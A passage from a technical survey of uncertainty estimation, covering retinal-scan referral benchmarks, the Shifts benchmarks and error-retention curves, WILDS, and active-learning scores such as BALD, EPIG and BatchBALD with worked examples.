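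Which class was rarer? Band and colleagues don't report the class balance of the kept scans, so any answer is an inference. Two invented sets of 1,000 kept scans would both fit the reported numbers:

- If 900 scans are diseased and 100 healthy, the model could call 846 of the diseased scans and 36 of the healthy scans correctly. Its accuracy would be 88.2%, and its AUROC would be about 0.65 if nearly all its predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1.
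- If 900 scans are healthy and 100 diseased, it could call 846 of the healthy scans and 36 of the diseased scans correctly, with the same accuracy and AUROC.

The difference matters to patients because the model misses 54 cases of disease in the first set and 64 in the second. Those 64 are nearly two thirds of all the cases it kept in the second set.

The benchmark also reports the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which favours the first set. AUPRC measures the share of flagged scans that are truly diseased, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. A random ranking scores the share of all scans that are diseased, so AUPRC tends to be high when most scans are diseased. On APTOS, MC dropout's AUPRC was 0.888 with no referral and averaged 0.916 over all referral rates. In the second set, only 36 of the 90 scans that the model flags are diseased, and precision that low at high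 referral rates would have pulled the average well below 0.916. It therefore seems likely that the kept scans were mostly diseased and that the model confidently called many of the few healthy ones diseased.

Band and colleagues tested a related explanation by resampling APTOS to match the mix of grades in EyePACS. Referral improved slightly but was still much worse at high referral rates than on EyePACS, and the order of the models barely changed. They conclude that something else, such as the cameras or the patient population, is responsible. But the mix can still differ among the scans that a model doesn't refer, so class balance may still account for part of the gap between accuracy and AUROC.

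A drop in AUROC after referral doesn't by itself show that the uncertainty score is bad. Suppose a model predicts each patient's true probability of disease, which is 1% for 900 patients and 90% for the other 100. Its expected accuracy is 98.1% and its AUROC is about 0.95. Referring the 100 patients is the right choice, because the model has a 10% chance of error on each of them and only 1% on each of the others. Expected accuracy on the remaining patients rises to 99%, but they all have the same predicted probability, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. The theory of selective prediction is about minimising an average loss over individual inputs, whereas AUROC depends on pairs of inputs.

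Accuracy gives cleaner evidence about the score, because we can compare it between the referred scans and the kept ones. On EyePACS, MC dropout was right on 97.4% of the kept half. Its overall accuracy was 90.9%, so it was right on 84.4% of the referred half, which contained most of its errors. On APTOS, it was right on 88.1% of the kept half and 85.5% of the referred half, so the scans sent to the doctor would have been hardly more error-prone than the rest. Mean-field variational inference separated the error-prone scans much better there, with 92.1% accuracy on the kept half and 76.1% on the referred half.

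MC dropout's uncertainty failed on the Indian scans, but calling it worse than random referral would be too harsh if the aim is to avoid wrong diagnoses. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. Averaged over all referral rates on APTOS, the single mean-field network is second of twelve by AUROC but sixth by accuracy, behind the deep ensemble.

### The separation test on the same models

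The appendix to the RETINA Benchmark includes a dataset-separation test, which measures how well each model's entropy separates the shifted scans from the ordinary EyePACS test scans. The benchmark ran the same twelve models through this test and the referral test, so their rankings can be compared directly. The referral columns below show averages over all referral rates on the shifted scans. The radial ensemble uses a variant of mean-field variational inference that samples the weights differently.

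| Model | Country shift: separation AUROC | Country shift: referral, AUROC | Severity shift: separation AUROC | Severity shift: referral, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | **0.524** | **0.920** | 0.604 | 87.6% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.512 | 0.887 | 0.513 | 86.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.417 | 0.807 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| MC dropout | 0.376 | 0.797 | 0.349 | **97.1%** |
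| Plain network | 0.376 | 0.747 | 0.440 | 90.4% |
| Radial ensemble | 0.365 | 0.762 | **0.797** | 60.3% |

Under country shift, the two tests rank the twelve models in nearly the same order. Their rank correlation is about 0.93 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse), or about 0.81 if the referral test uses accuracy instead of AUROC. This is probably because a model that is overconfident on the Indian scans does badly on both tests. It gives those scans low entropy, so they look familiar, and it keeps many that it gets wrong instead of referring them.

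Under severity shift, the order nearly reverses, with a rank correlation of about −0.79. The radial ensemble was the best of the twelve at separating severe scans from milder ones and the worst at referral. It missed the most cases, recognising disease in only 54% of the severe scans, but it was uncertain about those scans, which raised its separation score. MC dropout recognised disease in 86% and was usually more certain about the severe scans than about ordinary ones. That confidence was mostly justified, since severe disease looks like a stronger version of moderate disease, but it gave MC dropout the lowest separation score.

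Despite the agreement under country shift, ten of the twelve models scored below chance on the separation test, and the best reached only 0.524. A developer who required a good separation score before deployment would have rejected every model, including the mean-field ensemble, which handled referral on the Indian scans well. The separation test was useful here only for comparing models.

These correlations are rough because they come from only twelve models, six of which are ensembles of the other six. They still show that the same two tests can agree on one shift and disagree sharply on another, even when the kind of scan, the architecture and the team running the tests stay the same.

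### How much the setup decides

Filos and colleagues found that uncertainty-based referral helped every Bayesian method on APTOS. With MC dropout, accuracy rose by 5.5 points when half the scans were referred to a doctor. In the RETINA Benchmark, MC dropout gained 1.3 points on APTOS, and its AUROC fell. Mean-field variational inference rose from one of the weaker methods in the first study to one of the best in the second. The network, image preprocessing and tuning all changed between the two studies, so the cause of these differences is hard to identify.

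Band and colleagues varied some of these choices. In their main results, they picked the training settings using only EyePACS scans. In a second round, they used a mixture that also included 733 labelled APTOS scans, which served only to choose settings and not to train the networks. With the mixture, the radial ensemble's average referral AUROC on the APTOS test scans rose from 0.762, the second lowest of the twelve models, to 0.953, the highest. On EyePACS it fell from 0.895 to 0.806. The single mean-field network's AUROC on APTOS fell from 0.887 to 0.843.

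Preprocessing also affected the results. Before training, the team subtracted the local average colour from each photograph, using a setting taken from the winner of the original competition. Changing that setting raised the deep ensemble's APTOS AUROC at 70% referral from 0.674 to 0.822, a bigger gap than that between most methods.

The benchmark's results apply to particular combinations of method, network, preprocessing and tuning, so they don't show that mean-field variational inference is generally good under country shift or that MC dropout is generally bad. For a hospital in a new country, the most useful lesson may be that a few hundred local labelled scans can change which model it should use.

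### What simulated referral leaves out

The retinal benchmarks test total uncertainty and provide little evidence about epistemic uncertainty on its own. In a yes/no task, total uncertainty depends only on the averaged probability, so the two small ensembles from the first section would refer a scan at the same threshold, even though only one has members that disagree. A method can do well on these benchmarks if its averaged probabilities are good, even if it doesn't separate ignorance from noise.

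These simulations don't score the doctor's decisions, because a referred scan drops out of the calculation. With MC dropout, the model alone would get 91 of 1,000 ordinary EyePACS scans wrong. If it refers half, it gets 13 wrong among those it keeps, so the other 78 errors are among the 500 referred scans. A doctor who misjudges 10% of those would make 50 errors, for a total of 63. If the doctor misjudges 15.6%, referral doesn't reduce errors at all. Doctors could plausibly misjudge more of the referred scans than of ordinary ones, because the referred scans are the hard ones, and Leibig and colleagues cite a report that about 10% of the EyePACS images were ungradable by UK standards.

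The benchmarks also set the uncertainty threshold for referral after seeing the test scans. They rank all the scans by the model's uncertainty and cut the list at exactly 50% or 70%. A clinic sees patients one at a time, so it has to fix a threshold in advance, usually using scans from somewhere else. MC dropout tended to be more certain about Indian scans than American ones, so a threshold that refers half of the American scans would probably refer fewer than half of the Indian ones, even though the model makes more mistakes on them.

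Band and colleagues show how a clinic could use a curve of accuracy against referral rate. A clinic that wants 95% accuracy would pick the lowest rate that reaches it, and one with enough doctors for 20% of its patients would look up the accuracy at 20%. This works only if the curve still holds for the new patients. They recommend using the curve this way for severity shift, where accuracy rose steadily with the referral rate.

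Neither benchmark sets a penalty for a referral or a mistake. The RETINA tables give results at 50% and 70% referral, which would leave a doctor with at least half of the work, and the areas under the curves weight every referral rate equally. Accuracy also treats a missed case and a false alarm alike. Only 19.2% of the EyePACS test scans show moderate disease or worse, so a model that called every scan healthy would be 80.8% accurate, compared with 74.2% for a single radial network. MC dropout makes 13 errors on 500 scans it does not refer, and its accuracy would be the same whether all or none of them were missed cases.

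### Studies in 2026

Later work has moved to networks pretrained on very large image collections. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) extend the RETINA Benchmark's test to three diseases, with over 242,000 photographs from 32 datasets. They keep the pretrained networks fixed and train only a small classifier on top.

Referral worked poorly for diabetic retinopathy. With the model's error rate capped at 5%, the best combination of network and score let it handle only 6.0% of the scans. MC dropout looked much better in the RETINA Benchmark, with a 2.6% error rate on half of EyePACS, but the new classifiers were weaker to begin with (AUROCs of about 0.79 to 0.82, compared with 0.914) and their scans came from many more sources.

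Disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble was a worse guide to referral than the largest predicted probability for all nine combinations of disease and network. The result agrees with the earlier evidence on failure detection, but it may understate what ensembles can do, because the members shared all their pretrained layers and differed only in the last layer.

Averaging predictions over altered copies of each photograph helped a lot for some diseases and hurt for others. For one network detecting age-related macular degeneration, another cause of blindness, averaging lowered the diagnostic AUROC from 0.883 to 0.810 but raised the share of scans the model could handle at 5% error from 0.3% to 39.3%. This is a second case in which AUROC and the error rate among kept scans lead to opposite conclusions.

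*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026), a smaller study, finds the same problem with new countries and cameras. It starts from RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal images. On 366 APTOS scans, referring the 73 most uncertain left no missed cases among the rest. On a different dataset, DDR, the same model still missed 519 cases among the roughly 80% of scans it kept. A model trained on DDR missed 129 cases before referral and 72 after. Its mutual information was a weaker guide to which scans to refer than its entropy, as the theory of selective prediction would suggest. Counting missed cases also avoids the ambiguity in accuracy.

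*Not Just How Much, But Where* uses the same kind of scans, but it pools 39,970 photographs from EyePACS, APTOS and Messidor-2 instead of training on one collection and testing on another. It splits the epistemic score into a part for each disease grade, so that a clinic could respond more strongly to uncertainty about a sight-threatening grade than about a mild one. This addresses the fact that some mistakes are more harmful than others, but it doesn't test whether the score still works on scans from a different country.

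All of these studies use stored photographs that were already labelled. A clinical trial would have to let the model's threshold decide which patients see a doctor, then measure missed disease, unnecessary appointments and doctors' time. Jebeli and colleagues note that regulators have already approved several automated retinal screening systems, but that worries about silent failures still limit their use. They want researchers to evaluate referral systematically before clinics rely on it. They also point to a 2026 case study by Kim and colleagues that compares a model's uncertainty with that of clinicians, a comparison that a referral curve can't provide.

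## The Shifts benchmarks on industrial and medical data

The retinal benchmarks use one kind of photograph. Most other tests of uncertainty estimates around 2021 used small tables or small image collections, often with artificial shifts such as blur. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced three large datasets to test these estimates on the kinds of data that commercial services handle. The data come from the weather, translation and self-driving services of Yandex, a Russian internet company, and include shifts that arise in ordinary use.

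### Three tasks and their splits

Each dataset has matched test data, which resemble the training data, and shifted test data, which differ from them in known ways:

| Task | Training data | Matched test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather prediction | 3,129,592 weather-station records from tropical, dry and mild climates, September 2018 to early April 2019 | 561,105 records, same climates and months | 576,626 records from snowy and polar climates, mid-May to early July 2019 |
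| Translation from English to Russian | 62 million sentence pairs, mostly news and parliamentary text | 3,000 news sentences | 3,063 sentences from Reddit |
| Vehicle motion prediction | 388,406 scenes from Moscow without rain or snow | 26,865 scenes, same conditions | 9,939 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor in any weather |

The weather models receive 123 features, many of them from existing forecasting systems, and predict the air temperature and one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation. The training months were mostly northern winter and the shifted months mostly northern summer, so "snowy" describes the climate of the place rather than the weather on the day.

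The Reddit sentences contain slang, misspellings and emoji. Editors corrected the mistakes before Yandex's translators wrote the reference translations, but the models had to translate the original text.

Each driving scene lasts ten seconds. A model gets a detailed map and the first five seconds of movement, and predicts where particular vehicles will go in the next five. Yandex deliberately included extra scenes where its system had made mistakes, so even the Moscow scenes are probably harder than typical driving.

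Each task also has a development set with a different shift from the final test. For driving, the shifted development scenes come from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin. Using a different shift matters because tuning on the same shift as the final test can change how the methods rank, as it did in the RETINA Benchmark. The team also ran a public competition on the datasets at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2021. Competitors had the development data from July to early October, then two weeks with a new test set whose correct answers the organisers withheld. They had to submit a prediction and an uncertainty score for every input.

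### The error-retention curve

The benchmark's main measure is the area under the error-retention curve (R-AUC). To draw the curve, a researcher replaces the model's predictions with the true answers, from most to least uncertain, and records the average error over the whole test set after each replacement.

Suppose a model makes five temperature forecasts. From least to most uncertain, their squared errors are 1, 0, 4, 1 and 9. The total is 15, so the average error is 3 before any replacement. Replacing the most uncertain forecast removes the 9 and leaves 6, and the average over all five inputs falls to 1.2. The whole curve is:

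| Forecasts kept | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error left | 15 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all five | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average of the last row is 1.12. A perfect ranking, which replaces the largest errors first, would give 0.96, and a random ranking would give 1.8 on average. So 1.12 is 81% of the way from the random score to the perfect one.

With four forecasts kept, selective risk would be 6/4 = 1.5, but the retention curve always divides by the total number of inputs. If each forecast is scored only as right or wrong, the curve therefore shows the generalised risk, and the R-AUC equals the AUGRC.

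The retention curve also works for errors of different sizes, such as a forecast that is off by one degree or by ten. The AUGRC formula based on accuracy and failure AUROC doesn't apply to such errors, but on a large test set the area for a random ranking is always half the average error, which gives a simple reference point.

The curve treats the person who takes over as infallible. This is the same optimistic assumption as in the retinal simulations.

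### Robustness and uncertainty in one number

*Introducing the Shifts Challenge*, a post by OATML, the Oxford machine learning group in the project, explains why the designers didn't use the dataset-separation test. A few Moscow scenes might have extremely dense traffic, and a model that predicts them badly should be uncertain about them even though they come from the training city. Some Tel Aviv scenes may look much like Moscow, and a model that predicts them well need not be uncertain. A test that treats every Moscow scene as familiar and every Tel Aviv scene as unfamiliar penalises the right behaviour in both cases.

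The designers also wanted a single number for ranking competitors. They thought a model should be robust where it can be and uncertain where it can't, and that the two qualities matter equally. Their metric, the R-AUC, falls when either the predictions or the uncertainty ranking improves.

The R-AUC doesn't show whether an improvement comes from better predictions or better uncertainty estimates. For the precipitation task, the AUGRC formula can separate the two. A single model was right on 55.5% of the test records and had an R-AUC of 0.180, while an ensemble of ten was right on 57.3% and had an R-AUC of 0.164. These figures imply failure AUROCs of about 0.67 and 0.70. With the single model's failure AUROC, the ensemble would have had an R-AUC of about 0.171, so slightly more than half of its advantage came from better predictions.

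For temperature, about two thirds of the ensemble's improvement in R-AUC over the single model came from better ranking. The single model's mean squared error was about 4.67, so a random ranking would give an R-AUC of about 2.33. Its actual R-AUC was 2.32, so its uncertainty score was nearly useless for ranking predictions by error. The ensemble had a mean squared error of 4.00 and an R-AUC of 1.34, well below the 2.00 expected from a random ranking.

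Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that the R-AUC can depend more on the predictions than on the uncertainty estimates, especially when most errors are about the same size. They therefore add a measure based on whether each prediction is acceptable, which for temperature means within one degree. At each retention level they calculate the F1 score, which combines the share of kept predictions that are acceptable with the share of acceptable predictions that are kept. The F1-AUC is the area under the curve of F1 score against retention, and higher is better. It also reflects both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates, but depends more on the ranking by uncertainty.

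Both areas average over every retention level. But the designers say a system for any of these tasks should hand over at most 5% of its inputs, so they also report F1 at 95% retention.

### Results on the three tasks

All the models did worse on the shifted data. The temperature ensemble's root mean square error rose from 1.52 to 2.37 degrees, and the precipitation ensemble's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 46.7%. The translation ensemble's average quality score, which measures overlap with the reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 30.9 to 23.6.

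The next table compares each ensemble's R-AUC with the area for a random ranking, which is half the ensemble's average error. The last column gives the AUROC of the same uncertainty score for telling shifted inputs from matched ones.

| Task | R-AUC | Random ranking | Reduction | Separation AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | 10.57 | 32.6 | 68% | 0.521 |
| Temperature | 1.335 | 2.00 | 33% | 0.660 |
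| Precipitation class | 0.164 | 0.214 | 23% | 0.662 |
| Translation | 34.57 | 36.4 | 5% | **0.801** |

The driving score was the best at finding large errors but could hardly detect a new city. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the future of any scene is already so uncertain that the change of city adds little to the score. In translation, the score detected Reddit sentences fairly well but hardly helped to find the worst translations.

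The reductions aren't directly comparable across tasks, because the best possible reduction depends on how much the errors vary in size. For precipitation, a perfect ranking would have an area of 0.091, so the ensemble achieved about 40% of the possible improvement over a random ranking. Malinin and colleagues plot the perfect curves for all the tasks but don't give their areas. Translation errors were mostly similar in size, so even a perfect ranking would have achieved a smaller reduction on that task.

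Since the R-AUC pools matched and shifted data, a score can lower it just by telling the two apart. A score that ranked every shifted precipitation record as more uncertain than every matched one, but ordered the records at random within each group, would have a separation AUROC of 1. With the ensemble's accuracies, its R-AUC would be about 0.187, which is better than random but worse than the 0.164 of the ensemble's own score, whose separation AUROC was only 0.66. Much of a score's usefulness therefore depends on how it orders records within each group.

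The driving task also shows how the joint measure can rank the less accurate model higher. Models in this task predict up to five possible paths for a vehicle and give each a confidence. OATML planned to rank competitors by the average distance between these paths and the true one, weighted by confidence. At a T-junction, where a car will turn either left or right, a single path straight ahead can score better on this measure than predicting both turns. The paper therefore adds a measure based on the likelihood that the model gives to the true path, which gives a better score for predicting both turns.

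On the likelihood measure, an ensemble of Deep Imitative Models had a lower average error than an ensemble of simpler behavioural cloning networks (56.7 compared with 65.2). But its R-AUC was higher (15.2 compared with 10.6) because its uncertainty score was worse at finding the large errors. A company that can't hand over any scenes would do better with the model that has the lower average error, even if its R-AUC is higher.

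### Total and epistemic scores on the same forecasts

The weather task gives the clearest comparison of total and epistemic uncertainty, because Malinin and colleagues computed both from the same predictions, made by an ensemble of ten decision-tree models.

| Task | Score | F1-AUC | Separation AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Total variance | **0.524** | 0.660 |
| Temperature | Variance of the members' predicted means (epistemic) | 0.498 | **0.783** |
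| Precipitation class | Largest probability (total) | **0.582** | 0.662 |
| Precipitation class | Entropy (total) | 0.579 | 0.668 |
| Precipitation class | Mutual information (epistemic) | 0.570 | **0.834** |

The total uncertainty scores were better at finding poor predictions, which fits the theory, in which the ideal score for withholding predictions includes noise. The epistemic scores were much better at recognising shifted records. Choosing mutual information for its separation AUROC would have made error detection slightly worse, while choosing the largest probability would have made shift detection much worse.

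The best model also depended on the test. Combining the decision-tree ensemble with an ensemble of neural networks raised the best F1-AUC for temperature to 0.541. But the decision trees alone remained better at detecting shifted records, with an AUROC for mutual information on the precipitation task of 0.834, against 0.825 for the combination.

One reason the epistemic score was less useful for finding errors may be that the shifted records are harder to forecast even for a model that has seen similar ones. Malinin and colleagues retrained the temperature ensemble with additional records from the missing climates and months. Its average absolute error on the shifted test records fell from 1.75 to 1.53 degrees, and the gap between that error and its error on the matched records fell from 0.64 to 0.39 degrees. The extra records may have lacked some combinations of climate and season, so part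 of the remaining gap could still come from a lack of knowledge. But some of it probably comes from noise or missing measurements, which an epistemic score should not measure.

### Brain scans and ship engines in Shifts 2.0

Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts 2.0*, added two tasks in which errors can be costly.

The medical task is to mark multiple sclerosis lesions on three-dimensional MRI scans of the brain. It adds a low-data setting, with only 33 training scans, from Rennes, Bordeaux, Lyon and Best. Another 33 scans from the same places form the matched test set, and 74 from Lausanne form the shifted one. The hospitals differ in their scanners, image resolution and instructions to the experts who marked the lesions. The Lausanne scans are private, so researchers have to submit their models to be run on them.

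The models give a prediction and an uncertainty score for each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). The team measures accuracy with a version of the Dice score, which compares the predicted lesion area with the experts' marking. They adjusted it because the ordinary Dice score tends to be higher for patients with more lesions. These are the results for a standard convolutional network (U-Net) and a version that uses a transformer for part of the work (UNETR):

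| Model | Dice, matched | Dice, Lausanne | R-AUC, matched | R-AUC, Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single U-Net | 67.6% | 55.8% | 2.77 | 9.87 |
| U-Net ensemble | 68.9% | 57.5% | 1.76 | 7.40 |
| Single UNETR | 69.3% | 56.8% | 1.95 | 6.47 |
| UNETR ensemble | **71.4%** | **59.5%** | **0.63** | **2.88** |

On the Lausanne data, the UNETR ensemble's Dice score was only two points higher than the U-Net ensemble's, but its R-AUC was less than half as high, so it was much better at identifying the voxels that an expert should correct.

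On the shifted development scans, a U-Net ensemble made with MC dropout had a lower Dice score than its single-network counterpart (44.7% compared with 48.4%) but a better R-AUC (6.77 compared with 8.76). The Shifts team takes this as evidence for the value of measuring epistemic uncertainty. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the ensemble used an epistemic score and the single network used entropy. Both the predictions and the score changed, so the comparison can't show how the ensemble would have done with its own total uncertainty.

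The other task is to predict the engine power of a cargo ship from its speed, its load and the weather. The data are readings taken every minute over four years on one merchant ship, with 530,706 for training. The shifted test data were recorded later and in stronger winds. Later data differ because marine growth builds up on the hull and sensors drift. Wind is a proxy for unmeasured sea conditions.

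This task adds a synthetic test set whose target values are calculated with a physics model. The team could therefore create 2.5 million cases that evenly cover all combinations of conditions, including high speed in severe weather, which real captains avoid. Models that had learned only how the ship usually operates would fail on such cases.

On this synthetic test, an ensemble of formula-based models from the shipping software company DeepSea had a typical error of 1,204 kilowatts, compared with 1,427 for an ensemble of neural networks. But the neural networks had a slightly better R-AUC, 4.20 compared with 4.41 (in units of 100,000 square kilowatts), because their uncertainty scores identified the worst errors. On the real data, the neural networks were better on both measures.

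It is unclear whether a lower R-AUC is useful on a ship. R-AUC is calculated as if someone could supply the true power for the uncertain cases, but a captain planning a route has no one to ask. Malinin and colleagues say they don't know how route-planning software should use the uncertainty, or whether to judge the result by fuel consumption or something else. They are also unsure whether a map of uncertain voxels in a brain scan would help clinicians or distract them. Their benchmark tests whether uncertainty is higher where errors are larger, but it doesn't test any action that someone takes because of the uncertainty.

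They also warn that a model can do well by chance on any fixed test set, and they trust findings more if they hold on every Shifts dataset. The advantage of ensembles over single models nearly meets that standard. In the main comparisons, ensembles had lower R-AUCs than their single members on all the tasks, except that ensembling made the Deep Imitative Models for driving worse on the likelihood measure, from 14.3 to 15.2.

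### WILDS and the use of domain labels

WILDS, a collection released in 2020, also contains real shifts. Malinin and colleagues describe it as the most comprehensive resource for testing whether models generalise to new settings. It has six image datasets, three text datasets and one molecular dataset. It therefore covers more applications than Shifts, but is closer to the image and text classification tasks that researchers already studied.

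The WILDS benchmark measures how well models predict under distribution shift, but it doesn't score their uncertainty. A model that is wrong on a new hospital's images gets the same result whether it is confident or uncertain. Researchers could still compute retention curves on the WILDS data, since the test inputs have labels.

WILDS also provides domain labels, which identify the setting each example came from, such as a particular camera. Some training methods use these labels to look for patterns that hold across settings. Shifts has similar information, but it is meant for analysing results, and the benchmark assumes that nothing will indicate whether or how the inputs have shifted once a model is in use. This makes the uncertainty score more important, because it is the only warning that the inputs differ from the training data.

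## Choosing which examples to label

The benchmarks described so far evaluate an uncertainty score on a model that has finished training. Active learning uses the score to choose which examples to label and train on next. This seems the most direct test of an epistemic score, because it adds the missing data and measures how much the model improves.

### The loop and its learning curve

The usual form of active learning starts with a large pool of unlabelled inputs:

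1. People label a small random sample from the pool.
2. A model trains on the labelled examples.
3. The acquisition function gives each remaining input a number.
4. People label the inputs with the highest numbers, and these join the training set.
5. The model trains again, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out.

After each round, the researcher measures accuracy on a separate test set. Plotting it against the number of labels gives the learning curve. Most papers summarise the curve by its average height, the normalised area under the budget curve (NAUC). Here are invented accuracies for three ways of choosing labels:

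| Labels | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | NAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60% | 66% | 71% | 75% | 68% |
| Rule A | 60% | 72% | 76% | 78% | 71.5% |
| Rule B | 60% | 66% | 76% | 84% | 71.5% |

All three curves start at 60% because the first labels are collected before the rules choose any examples. Rule A passes 71% with 2,000 labels and random choice needs 3,000, so A saves about 1,000 labels. A and B have the same NAUC, but a laboratory that can afford 2,000 labels should use A and one that can afford 4,000 should use B. NAUC averages over label budgets, so it doesn't show which rule is better at a particular budget, just as the area under a risk–coverage curve doesn't show which method is better at a particular coverage.

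### Entropy, margin and BALD

The simplest acquisition functions use only the model's averaged prediction. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be its class probabilities, from largest to smallest.

- Entropy: −Σ p log₂ p. The loop labels the inputs where it is highest.
- Least confidence: 1 − p₁, again with the highest first.
- Margin: p₁ − p₂, the gap between the two leading classes. Here the loop labels the inputs where the gap is smallest.

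With two classes, entropy, least confidence and margin all produce the same ranking, but with more classes their rankings can differ. Suppose one input has probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Entropy would select the second input (1.57 bits against 1), and so would least confidence. Margin would select the first, because its top two probabilities are equal.

All three measure total uncertainty, so they can use up labels on inputs that are ambiguous to everybody. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) describe toy problems in which entropy repeatedly selects points near the boundary between classes or in noisy regions. They note that ranking by entropy is safe only if the noise is the same everywhere, because the noise term then adds the same amount to every score.

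BALD removes the noise term:

BALD(x) = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the single predictions

This is the mutual information from the entropy decomposition, so it is high when the candidate models are confident but disagree.

Houlsby and colleagues started from a different expression, the expected fall in the posterior's entropy after the label arrives. Computing it directly would require updating the posterior for every possible label of every candidate, or 10,000 updates for 1,000 candidates and ten classes. But this quantity is a mutual information, which is symmetric, so they could rewrite it using entropies of the label instead of the parameters. This form needs only the current posterior, and each entropy is a sum over a small number of classes. Choosing the best set of examples to label would still be intractable, so they choose one example at a time.

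### An input that the model will never meet

BALD measures information about the parameters, some of which may not affect the predictions that matter. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. The model predicts a number at each point on a line, and its predictions at two points are related only if the points are close together. We want predictions at points between 0 and 1, but we take measurements at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². With M = 10, the ten measurements lie between 10 and 100. Each one gives half a bit of information about the parameters, so their total BALD score is five bits, but they give practically no information about the predictions between 0 and 1. As M grows, the BALD score goes to infinity while the information about those predictions goes to zero.

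The replacement they propose, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), needs a target distribution, meaning the inputs on which someone will use the model:

EPIG(x) = average, over target inputs x\*, of (entropy of the prediction at x\* now − expected entropy at x\* once the model has the label of x)

For a classifier, ranking candidates by EPIG is the same as ranking them, lowest first, by the log loss expected under the model on the target inputs after the label is added. EPIG is therefore a model-based estimate of the expected error reduction, which is the optimal score for choosing a single label.

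For example, suppose a clinic is training a model to recognise a disease in eye photographs, and its pool contains a stray photograph of a dog's eye. A vet could label it, but the clinic will never treat a dog. Two things are unknown: how to read a pattern that appears in half of the clinic's patients, and how to read dogs' eyes. Each has two equally likely answers, and the answers are independent, so there are four candidate models. All four agree on patients without the pattern.

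| Photograph | Probability of disease under the candidates | Entropy | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred human eye | 0.5 under all four | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Dog's eye | 0.99 under two, 0.01 under two | 1 bit | **0.92 bits** | 0 |
| Human eye with the pattern | 0.9 under two, 0.1 under two | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | **0.16 bits** |

Entropy and margin can't separate the three photographs, because the averaged prediction is 0.5 for all of them. BALD rules out the blurred one, whose label wouldn't improve the model. But it ranks the dog first, because the candidate models disagree most strongly where no training data constrain them.

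Suppose the human eye is labeled "disease". The candidates that predicted 0.9 become nine times as plausible as the others, so the predicted probability of disease for the next patient with the pattern rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and the entropy of that prediction falls from 1 bit to 0.68. A "healthy" label would reduce the entropy by the same amount. The expected gain is therefore 0.32 bits for patients with the pattern and zero for the rest. The human eye's EPIG is the average over all patients, 0.16 bits. The dog's label changes no prediction about any patient, so its EPIG is zero.

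Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that deleting inputs like the dog requires knowing at the outset which inputs are relevant, and that rarity is a poor guide to relevance. An unusual input can share features with common ones, and its label may then be very informative about them.

The problem also gets worse as the pool grows, even if every input comes from the same source, because a larger pool contains more odd inputs and BALD selects the most extreme. As Bickford Smith and colleagues enlarged the pool, BALD's accuracy kept falling. They cite similar findings by Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) on answering questions about images, where BALD did no better than random choice on uncurated pools and beat it only after a lot of curation.

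Across the datasets and models tested, EPIG often gave notably better final predictions than BALD. The gains were largest when much of the pool was irrelevant, but they persisted when the pool came directly from the target distribution. According to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), MacKay had proposed EPIG in 1992 under the name "mean marginal information gain".

EPIG needs examples of target inputs, but not their labels. A hospital that can't send its own patients' scans to outside graders could use them as targets and pay for labels on a public collection. If no separate sample of target inputs exists, targets can be drawn from the pool instead. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that this could still work well compared with BALD.

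Whether ignoring the target is a fault depends on what the user knows. Houlsby and colleagues left the target out on purpose, because a learner may not know the loss or the test distribution in advance. They also gave a version of BALD that counts only information about chosen parameters. In the example, counting only information about the human pattern would cut the dog's score to zero. This version works when parameters have a meaning, but nobody can identify which weights in a neural network concern dogs.

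*Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG doesn't consider what a label reveals about a model's hyperparameters, such as how quickly a fitted curve can change. Early in training, this may be the most useful information a label can provide. EPIG also relies on the model's estimate of which inputs are related. If the model wrongly links dogs' eyes to human ones, the dog gets a high EPIG too.

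One way to reduce that dependence on approximate retraining is to use a model that can take in new labels without being retrained. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG to tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that read the labelled rows of a table as part of their input. To find the effect of a possible label, the method adds the candidate row with that label to the input and computes the new prediction at the target, without changing the network's weights.

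### Near-duplicates and joint predictions

Labels are usually collected in batches, because retraining after every label would take too long. Filling a batch with the inputs that have the highest individual scores tends to select near-duplicates, because near-duplicates have almost equal scores.

Suppose the clinic can label two photographs. It has two pictures of one eye with the unfamiliar pattern, and a different grader would label each. The candidates predict 0.9 and 0.1 for both pictures. A third photograph shows an unrelated pattern, for which the candidates predict 0.8 and 0.2. The individual BALD scores are 0.53, 0.53 and 0.28 bits, so the top two are the pictures of the same eye.

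Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal's BatchBALD (2019) scores the batch as a whole, by the mutual information between the parameters and all the labels together:

BatchBALD(x₁, x₂) = entropy of the pair of labels − average entropy of the pair under single candidates

For the two pictures of one eye, the candidates together give a probability of 0.41 to "both diseased", 0.41 to "both healthy" and 0.09 to each of the mixed results. The entropy of the pair is 1.68 bits, and subtracting the noise (0.47 bits for each label) leaves 0.74. Adding the individual scores would give 1.06. The second picture contributes only 0.21 bits, less than the 0.28 from the unrelated photograph, so the mixed batch has the higher score, 0.81.

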